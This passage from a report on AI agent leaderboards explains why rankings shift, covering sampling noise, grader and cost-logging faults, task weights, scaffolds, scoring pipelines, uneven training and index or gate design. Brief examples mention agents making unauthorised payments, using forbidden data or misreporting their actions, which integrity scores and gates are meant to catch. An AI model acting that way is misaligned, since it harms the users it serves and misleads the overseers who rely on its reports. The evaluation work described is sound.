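| Chance | Rerun the same agents with nothing changed | Reruns reorder the agents about as often as the change did |
| Grading or logging fault | Recalculate scores and costs from the raw records | The order changes although nobody has rerun an agent |
| Different task mixes | Compare agents on the same tasks with the same weights | The order within each kind of task holds, and only the totals change places |
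| Scaffold | Run every model in every scaffold, more than once | The order of models depends on the scaffold by more than reruns can explain |
| Scoring method | Score the same runs in another defensible way | The order depends on the scorer |
| Unequal preparation | Give every model the same practice | The rankings agree better afterwards |
| Different traits | Measure each trait in several ways | Measures of one trait agree with one another but not with measures of the other |

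The early checks take little effort, and the causes they detect can change a ranking in the same way as the causes that later checks detect. Several causes can also act at once, so finding one does not rule out the rest.

### Chance

Suppose agent A would solve 60% of all tasks of some kind and agent B 56%. A tester gives each agent its own random sample of 50 tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is:

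√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 50) = 0.099

The true difference of 0.04 is only 0.41 standard errors, so the weaker agent scores higher about one time in three. If the tester repeats the comparison with new tasks, the ranking will change about 45% of the time. Reducing the risk of a wrong order to 5% would take about 820 tasks per agent.

Giving both agents the same tasks makes their order less likely to reverse by chance, because a hard sample then lowers both scores. If their outcomes differ on 20% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference in scores falls to 0.063 and the order reverses about one time in four.

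An agent's score varies between runs even when the tasks stay the same. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of more than 1.5 points between runs of the same agent, even at temperature zero. If two agents truly differed by 2 points, comparing one run of each would put them in the wrong order at least one time in six.

Many reversals in a ranking may still be noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 66 pairs of language-model judges on how well their essay marks agreed with human marks. Correcting for each judge's strictness reversed the order of 16 pairs, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the agreement scale. It would have had to exceed 0.107 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. However, the test could not have detected small real reversals.

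### Faults in grading and logging

When a grader fails to run, the leaderboard usually records a zero, which looks the same as the agent failing the task. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) looked for such faults in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and τ²-bench by recalculating published results from stored records.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models on τ-bench airline tasks with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling scaffold and the Generalist, which is meant for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the Generalist's success rate was 13 percentage points lower overall and lower for eight of the nine models. From these results alone, a reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

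The grader caused the gap between Tool-Calling and the Generalist. τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, and the Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those conversations by the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the overall gap closed.

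Most of that gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. The rule counts these tasks as passed whenever the agent leaves the data unchanged. This leniency partly explains the tie, although the rule is equally lenient to both scaffolds. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's rate still rose from 0.28 to 0.33.

The grading fault also exaggerated how much the choice of scaffold changed the models' ranking. In Liu's results, the rank correlation between the two scaffolds' orderings of the nine models rises from roughly 0.6 to 0.85 once every conversation has a grade. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate. But Hardy and colleagues used runs from the same leaderboard, so the fault may have affected their estimate of scaffold effects on this benchmark too.

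A second fault inflated costs. The logging software recorded some model calls in both an outer and an inner layer, and the leaderboard added both. Costs were exactly double in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. Because the doubling was uneven, it can change which agents are on a cost-accuracy frontier. The leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed a run by Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 instead of $74.99. A factor of two cannot explain the ninefold cost difference on Online Mind2Web, though it could account for many smaller ones.

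The stored lists of agents' actions were also wrong. The grader replays the reference solution to find the correct final database, and in 68% of 2,334 airline records, the replayed actions ended up in the agent's list. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but its list contained the whole reference solution. Anyone who measured efficiency by counting the listed actions would have included some of the grader's.

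On τ²-bench, the problems came from regrading old runs with new code:

- An announced correction to the banking tasks reversed 4 of the 136 pairs of submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The release notes listed the changes but did not warn that old and new scores were not comparable.
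- On telecom tasks, the regrading command misread four files and rebuilt the test without the simulated customer's tools. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the command still finished normally.

The first of these was a proper correction, so a change of rank after regrading does not always mean that something has gone wrong.

Liu reported the three faults in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on 3 September 2026. On 7 October, a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. According to the notes, the Generalist's scores are a lower bound and the leaderboard overstates some costs. By 3 November, the team had not recalculated the costs, and the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's separate reports.

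Liu recommends that leaderboards publish the share of runs that the grader scored, label each recorded action with whoever took it, and state which version of the grading code produced each score. A reader who saw "30% success, 51% graded" would have known not to compare the scaffolds.

### Different task mixes

Suppose agent A leads by 6 points on the project that supplies 80% of a benchmark's tasks, and agent B leads by 9 points on the project that supplies the other 20%. A leads overall by 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 9, or 3 points. If the first project's share fell below 60%, B would lead, even though neither agent had changed.

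Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, proposes a procedure for deciding whether a ranking justifies calling one agent better than another. The analyst first states which mix of tasks matters, who or what decides whether a run succeeded, and how large a difference has to be to matter (Huang uses 2 points). The analyst then recalculates each agent's score for that mix:

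score = sum over kinds of task of (weight of that kind × success rate on it)

Each pair of agents receives the first of these labels that applies:

1. Unsupported: one agent has no runs on a kind of task that the mix includes.
2. Verifier-sensitive: experts and an automatic scorer pick different winners.
3. Underpowered: the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, or the difference is smaller than 2 points.
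4. Target-sensitive: the new mix reverses the winner, or clearly changes the gap by more than 2 points.
5. Stable: none of the above.

In simulations with known answers, the procedure chose the right label in 95.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the scenario. A simpler rule that ignored uncertainty wrongly identified the task mix as the cause in 47 of 300 trials in which one agent was better throughout.

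Huang applied the procedure to three public leaderboards, using expert labels for AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agents' runs.

| Leaderboard | Agents | Pairs | Stable | Target-sensitive | Underpowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Top 10 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 39 |
| AgentRewardBench | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

For SWE-bench Verified, Huang gave equal weight to each of the 12 software projects that supply its tasks. This changed the estimated gap by at least 2 points for 31 of the 45 pairs, but only one pair was clearly sensitive to the new weights. After Huang corrected for testing 45 pairs at once, no difference was clear.

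Some of this uncertainty comes from the weighting, because a project with few tasks counts as much as one with many. For one leading agent, the interval ran from 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as it would be for a plain success rate on 500 tasks. Agents in the top 10 also have similar scores because they were selected for scoring high. The results are good evidence that small gaps near the top of a leaderboard mean little, but they do not apply to large gaps further down.

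On τ²-bench, giving equal weight to airline, retail and telecom tasks moved scores by at most 2.2 points, and none of the six pairwise comparisons among the four agents showed a clear difference. If those agents change places, chance is therefore a more likely explanation than task mix. Chance could also explain ranking changes in the industrial maintenance contest, whose public and hidden scores each came from only 11 tasks.

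### Scaffolds

A scaffold explains a change in rank only if swapping scaffolds changes results more than rerunning the same one does. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the two using seven models and three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks they used, swapping scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning a single scaffold did.

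The models also ranked in nearly the same order in all three scaffolds. When scores were averaged over repeated runs, only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed places with other models. It ranked second with OpenCode, joint second with Claude Code and fourth with mini-SWE-agent. But with 45 tasks, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of a dozen points between two scaffolds.

Larger samples revealed some real differences between scaffolds. On 445 other tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent when running Qwen3.8-27B. The lower scores were associated with answers that hit the length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. But Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

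Scaffolds matter more when a model has little room for its record of the run. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens at a time. Changing the scaffold to shorten old tool results and respond when the model repeated work or stalled raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same changes helped three other models. If every model gets these changes, their ranking may stay the same, but it can shift on a leaderboard where each developer chooses its own scaffold.

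### Scoring methods

Two scorers can work as intended and still rank agents differently. On AgentRewardBench, human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o mini judge ranked GPT-4o first. Huang found the judge overestimated success by 7.9 points and an automatic check underestimated it by 8.6, and each reversed the order of one of the six pairs. An integrity gate can also reorder models, as it did on τ-bench retail, but the scores with and without the gate are meant to differ.

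Changing how a benchmark collects and marks answers can reorder models even more. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They kept the questions and reference answers but standardised the prompts, length limits and marking rules where they could. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions, the rank correlation between the original and standardised results was −0.47.

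Some of the original scores came from faults. One benchmark limited answers to five tokens, below the minimum GPT-5.4's provider allowed, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. Other differences came from reasonable scoring choices, such as whether to accept an alternative name for a hacking group. Two benchmarks both ask which group carried out an attack, but their rankings of the ten models had a Kendall's tau of only 0.24. They treat alternative names and partly correct answers differently, so the low agreement may not mean that they measure two abilities.

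Berriche and colleagues also report that one principal component explains 95.25% of the variance in the scores, which they interpret as a single broad dimension of performance. However, they describe a table with tasks as rows and models as columns, and say they standardised the columns. A dominant component in such a table could mean only that the same tasks are hard for all the models. The change on MMLU-CS is clearer evidence that ranks can be unstable even when only one construct is measured, because the questions stayed the same.

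### Unequal preparation

Some models have had more training than others on the kind of task in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating with leaked test questions. One developer may legitimately include many mathematics problems in its training data, while another includes more reading exercises. Their models could then rank differently on mathematics and reading even if they would do equally well given equal training on those tasks.

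Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Before testing on each benchmark, they trained a separate copy of every model on the same examples, so that all the models had equal practice.

| Measure | Without extra training | With the same extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
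| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau between mathematics and language-understanding benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks after every model got the same short practice. We would expect this if the rankings had originally differed because of uneven practice. If they had differed because of lasting differences between abilities, most of the disagreements should have remained. A model that was strong at language but weak at mathematics, for example, would have stayed that way.

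The extra training could also have created some of the agreement. All 24 scores now share a method effect, because each depends partly on how well a model learns from a short period of training. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Among models without chat training, those that were better at predicting new text before the extra training also tended to rank higher after it, with an average tau of 0.78. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may be better both at predicting text and at learning.

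The choice of training examples also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset supplied its 1,000 training examples. They instead gave each model one worked example and let it practise on the test questions without seeing the answers, rewarding responses that matched the model's own most common answer. Specialised mathematics models had led their common base model by 27 points on average, but this lead almost vanished after the practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage, as would be expected if it were really more capable.

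Neither experiment included agents, so we don't know whether the result applies to them, but agents do seem to have had uneven practice. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also withdrew a scaffold called Few-Shot because its prompt contained examples from the test. In Liu's results, GPT-4.1 ranked second with Few-Shot and eighth with another scaffold, Tool-Calling, among the nine models that ran in both. The scaffolds differ in other ways, so the leaked examples may not explain the whole difference in rank.

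Repeating the experiment with agents would be difficult because many benchmarks have no training tasks and some companies make it hard for others to train their models. Researchers could instead give every agent the same practice tasks and worked examples in its prompt, then check whether rankings on new tasks agree more closely.

Another limitation of equal practice is that it measures what a model could do after training, whereas many buyers will use an agent unchanged and need to know what it does now. This matters especially for integrity, because if a short course in following rules made every agent equally compliant, the original differences would still affect anyone who used the agents without it.

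### Different traits and stable rankings

If rankings still differ after the other checks, the benchmarks may measure different traits, but that conclusion needs positive evidence. For example, scores for refusing harmful tasks and resisting jailbreaks still agreed after adjustment for ability. An unexplained reversal between one success score and one honesty score is much weaker evidence, because each score may have its own faults.

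It can be hard to tell whether a ranking changed because two benchmarks measure different traits or because small errors reordered close scores. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 language-model judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with people's preferences, and nineteenth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers. The two benchmarks could be measuring different traits. But the judges' MT-Bench scores spanned only 13.5 points, an average of 0.7 between neighbours, so small errors could move a judge several places. Repeating both tests with new items would show whether Llama's two positions persist.

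A change in ranking is therefore not enough to show that a leaderboard measures several constructs. Rankings can also stay the same when it does, because agents can fall in the same order on distinct traits. If each new generation of agents became both better at coding and more careful about rules, the rankings on the two traits might always match. A developer could still change one trait without the other, and a buyer would still need to know how often each agent broke a rule.

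Rankings can also be stable because the results share a measurement method. The Generalist trailed Tool-Calling for eight of nine models, but much of the gap came from the missing grades rather than a real weakness. Language-model judges could create similar consistency if they all favoured long or polished answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple models using only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55% to 67% of the verdicts in five public datasets. If each verdict were a choice between two answers, random guessing would match about half, so surface form explains only part of the agreement.

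Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. To check a judge that scores integrity, a tester could first reword an agent's final message without changing its meaning, then alter one fact so that the message misreports what the agent did. If the verdict changes after the first edit but not the second, the judge is grading style, even if it ranks the agents consistently.

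## Choosing between one index, separate scores and a pass-or-fail gate

Leaderboard publishers can combine their measurements into one index, list separate scores, or apply a gate, which gives no credit to a run that breaks an important rule. The choice depends on how closely the scores are related and how readers will use them.

### One index or separate scores

One index makes sense when readers want a general ordering and a single factor accounts for most of the differences between agents. Success scores often meet the second condition, as they do on the leaderboard Zhu analysed. A formative index can also combine unrelated parts, but its publishers then have to defend the weights.

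Separate scores are better when readers value the traits differently. The table combines success and policy compliance on τ-bench's retail tasks, using figures from Procedure-Aware Evaluation.

| Weight on compliance | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (success only) | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 100% (compliance only) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

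Mistral leads Kimi by 0.07 on success and trails it by 0.23 on compliance. If an index gives compliance a weight of w and success a weight of 1 − w, Kimi ranks higher when 0.23w is greater than 0.07(1 − w), or when w is above about 23%. At that weight, one percentage point of compliance counts as much as about 0.3 points of success. The choice of weight is a value judgement, and a business that can easily reverse an agent's mistakes might give compliance less weight than a bank would.

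GPT-5 leads on both measures, so it ranks first whatever the weights. But a reader who saw only this index would not know how slow it was.

When an index weights two scores equally, the score that varies more across models has more influence on the total. Among these models, the gap between the lowest and highest scores is 0.41 for compliance and only 0.18 for success. Moving from lowest to highest therefore adds about 0.21 to a model's total for compliance, but 0.09 for success. Publishers can rescale the scores to have the same spread, but then the gain in success needed to offset a given loss in compliance depends on which agents are on the leaderboard.

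### What a gate prevents

A pass-or-fail gate suits violations that success should not offset, such as an unauthorised payment. But the gate applies only within a single run, so an agent can still offset violations in some runs by succeeding in others.

Suppose agent A completes 80% of its tasks properly, makes an unauthorised payment in 10% and fails harmlessly in 10%. Agent B completes 75% properly and fails harmlessly in the rest. A's gated score is 80% and B's is 75%, so A ranks first despite its unauthorised payments. If such payments are unacceptable, the leaderboard should also publish the violation rate and set a maximum for it. Checking a strict maximum takes many runs, because even an agent with no violations in 300 independent runs could have a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence.

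A gate also makes scoring errors more serious, because one false alarm removes all credit for a run. Publishers should therefore check a sample of rejected runs by hand and report the ungated score as well.

### How much the combining rule matters

Sometimes the choice of formula barely affects the ranking. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, tested 13 models on 97 industrial quality-control tasks. In these tasks an agent has to check, for example, that a measuring instrument is reliable before it analyses the instrument's data. If a check fails, the agent should stop or take another route. The score for each task is:

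reward = harmonic mean of four scores × (1 − misuse penalty) × integrity gate

The four scores cover whether the agent ran the required analyses, whether it avoided unnecessary ones, whether its numbers were right, and whether it correctly chose to continue, stop or change course. A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. The gate is 0 if the agent uses data it was not allowed to see, and 1 otherwise.

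Peng and colleagues recalculated the ranking with ten other ways of combining these parts, including an ordinary average and a version without the gate. All ten rankings correlated with the original at 0.98 or more. The same three models stayed at the top, and no model moved more than two places. Ranking by the choice of route alone correlated with the original at 0.90 and moved models by up to three places.

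The gate never changed a score because no agent gained access to forbidden data in any reported run. The misuse penalty applied in only 19% of runs and was usually small. The results therefore don't show how a gate would affect a ranking if agents often broke the rule.

A stable ranking can also hide an important weakness. On average across the 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of cases where they should have continued but in only 19% of matched cases where they should have stopped or changed course. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% on decisions to stop or change course but fell from 82% to 67% on decisions to continue. Its overall reward rose from 0.662 to 0.717, so that score alone does not show that its decisions to continue got worse.

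The size of the weakness depends on what counts as a violation. The scoring program penalises a forbidden calculation even if the agent warns readers not to rely on it. Experts reviewed 32 runs that the program had marked wrong for this kind of decision. In 17, the agent reported a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. In the other 15, the agent had withheld the invalid result or used an acceptable alternative. A gate based on the program's scoring would treat both groups the same way.

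### A strict rule that doubled a gap

In other cases, the rule greatly changes the scores. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three research agents on 70 management consulting tasks. Each response went through about 15 specific checks, and an expert also rated it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, such as accurate data and sound reasoning. The relaxed score weights the checks and the ratings equally. The strict score is the same, except that a zero on any criterion makes the score zero.

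| Agent | Relaxed score | Strict score | Responses with a zero | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.5 | 61.4 | 7 of 70 | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 52.6 | 21 of 70 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 29 of 70 | 12.9% |

The strict rule left the order unchanged but widened o3's lead over Claude from 11.3 points to 22.9. It lowered Claude's score by 11.65 points and o3's by only 0.06. The number of responses with a zero explains only part of this difference. o3 had 35 zeros in seven responses, so each of those responses already had zero on all five criteria and the rule had almost no points to remove. Claude's 62 zeros were spread over 29 responses, many of which scored reasonably well on other criteria. The rule lowered the scores of those 29 responses by an average of 28 points.

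The last column uses a separate pass-or-fail test. To be acceptable, a response needs an average rating of at least 2.5, a pass on at least 80% of the checks and no zeros. By this test, the three agents were statistically indistinguishable. The ban on zeros can never change the result, because a response with one zero can average at most 12/5, or 2.4, which is below the required 2.5. Asthana and colleagues found that the ban never rejected a response that the other two conditions would have accepted, but they keep it as a safeguard for future cases. Publishers should check that each part of a gate can affect the result.

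Changing the weights on the checks and ratings moved the strict scores by less than 1.5 points. The checks and ratings correlate at 0.80 across responses, and weights matter less when the parts of a score agree. For example, if two scores have equal spread, an equally weighted total and one weighted 25% to 75% correlate at 0.99 when the scores correlate at 0.80, at 0.89 when the scores are uncorrelated, and at 0.76 when the scores correlate at −0.50. Weights therefore need the most care when an index combines traits that are unrelated or opposed.

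### Leaving efficiency in or out

Publishers can also recalculate an index without one of its parts. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents on 62 tasks and scored up to eight aspects of each run, including correctness, recovery from failures and efficiency.

Leaving out efficiency increased Codex's average lead over OpenClaw from 7.20% to 8.19%, and the third agent DSH's lead over OpenClaw from 2.36% to 3.19%, but the order stayed the same. With only three agents, this is weak evidence that efficiency doesn't matter to rankings in general. DSH's small lead should also be treated with caution, since Tian and colleagues referred nearly half of the assessments made by two language-model judges for further examination.

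The separate scores are more useful here than either total. DSH and OpenClaw have almost identical scores for how they carried out their work (81.90 and 81.87 out of 100), but OpenClaw was more efficient (4.48 against 4.06 out of 5) and worse at recovering from failures (3.61 against 3.94). A user who cares mostly about efficiency or mostly about recovery would not consider the two agents equal.

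### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two widely used indices combine benchmarks in very different ways. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats benchmark scores as signs of one underlying capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which resembles the Rasch model but adds a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

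A benchmark's slope determines how quickly its scores rise with capability. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models in that range better.

Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the scores, so nobody sets the weights by hand. Editors still choose the benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says they look for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index values for 264 models.

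This approach can compare models that took different benchmarks, because it adjusts for their difficulty. But the adjustment assumes a single capability. If a model is unusually good at coding and most of its scores come from coding benchmarks, the index will overstate its general capability. Epoch AI's *Overview* points to separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which suit readers interested in those fields.

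The index supports claims that one model is more capable than another across a broad range of tasks, and claims about progress over time. Every value has a 90% interval, except those of the two models that fix the scale, but the intervals are calculated on the assumption that the one-capability model is correct. The index is a poor guide to efficiency because Epoch AI uses each model's best score across effort settings, regardless of cost. It also has no separate measure of integrity.

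### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and its publisher chose the weights. Version 5.0.1, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. These categories contain nine benchmarks, each weighted between 5% and 15%.

Three of the nine tests contain pass-or-fail gates. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, gives an agent no credit for a task if the agent does something the task forbids. FrontierCode gives zero to a code change that fails any essential check, and GDP.pdf requires an answer to meet every criterion. These gates affect the total, but a reader cannot tell from the total how often a model broke a rule.

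The index also gives 5% of its weight to not guessing on questions a model cannot answer, which affects comparisons between models with close totals. In November 2026, this part contributed about 2 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's total of about 62 and 4.5 to Gemini 4 Carbon's total of 60. If its weight rose to roughly 9% and the other weights shrank in proportion, the two models would tie. Someone using a model for legal research might reasonably want a weight above 9%.

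The index supports the claim that one model did better than another on this mix of tests. That claim does not require the tests to measure a single ability, and a high total does not mean a model is strong in every category. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports cost, time and tokens per task separately, so readers can decide how much efficiency matters.

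Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5 at 63 on version 4.1.1. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 in November, but the index had changed by then, so the lower score is not evidence that it is a worse model.

### Rank bands

A rank band shows the range of places an agent could plausibly hold on a leaderboard. Kovuru and Jannu run a leaderboard on which people compare two agents' work without knowing which agent did which. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes how to calculate rank bands for it. The method repeatedly draws a possible rating for each agent, based on the estimated uncertainty in that agent's rating, and ranks the agents again after each draw. An agent's band covers the middle 95% of its resulting ranks. The paper's example uses 211 invented votes.

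| Agent | Rating | 95% interval | Rank band | Share of draws in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1140 | 1073 to 1206 | 1 to 2 | 97.3% |
| B | 1050 | 988 to 1111 | 1 to 3 | 2.7% |
| C | 992 | 931 to 1053 | 2 to 4 | 0.1% |
| D | 941 | 877 to 1005 | 3 to 5 | 0.0% |
| E | 877 | 809 to 945 | 4 to 5 | 0.0% |

The intervals for A and B overlap, but A comes first in 97.3% of draws, so overlapping intervals do not mean that two agents are tied. Publishing each agent's share of first places alongside its interval makes this clear.

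The calculation needs votes from enough different people, because one person's votes tend to reflect the same preferences. If only three people had cast all 211 votes, Kovuru and Jannu would not publish an interval.

A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks can produce similar bands by repeatedly resampling the tasks and using each sample for every agent. Publishers can also show how ranks depend on the weights. In the retail example, as the weight on compliance rises from 10% to 50%, GPT-5 stays first while Kimi and Mistral move between second and third. The publisher should label this range separately because it reflects disagreement about values, which more data would not reduce. Neither kind of band accounts for faults such as missing grades.

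### A checklist for claims about a named trait

Someone who wants to know whether a leaderboard measures "integrity", "efficiency" or another named trait can ask:

1. Which observable behaviour counts towards the score, and does the formula also include another trait, as cost per success does?
2. Does the order of agents hold up when someone repeats the runs, draws new tasks or changes the scaffold?
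3. Does a different scoring method, such as human review, put the agents in a similar order?
4. Do several measures of the trait agree with one another more than they agree with measures of other traits, including among agents of similar ability?
5. Does the score predict relevant behaviour on tasks outside the leaderboard?
6. If the score is a composite, can readers see its parts, and does the order survive other reasonable weights?
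7. Does the leaderboard state its version, the share of runs it graded and the uncertainty in each rank?
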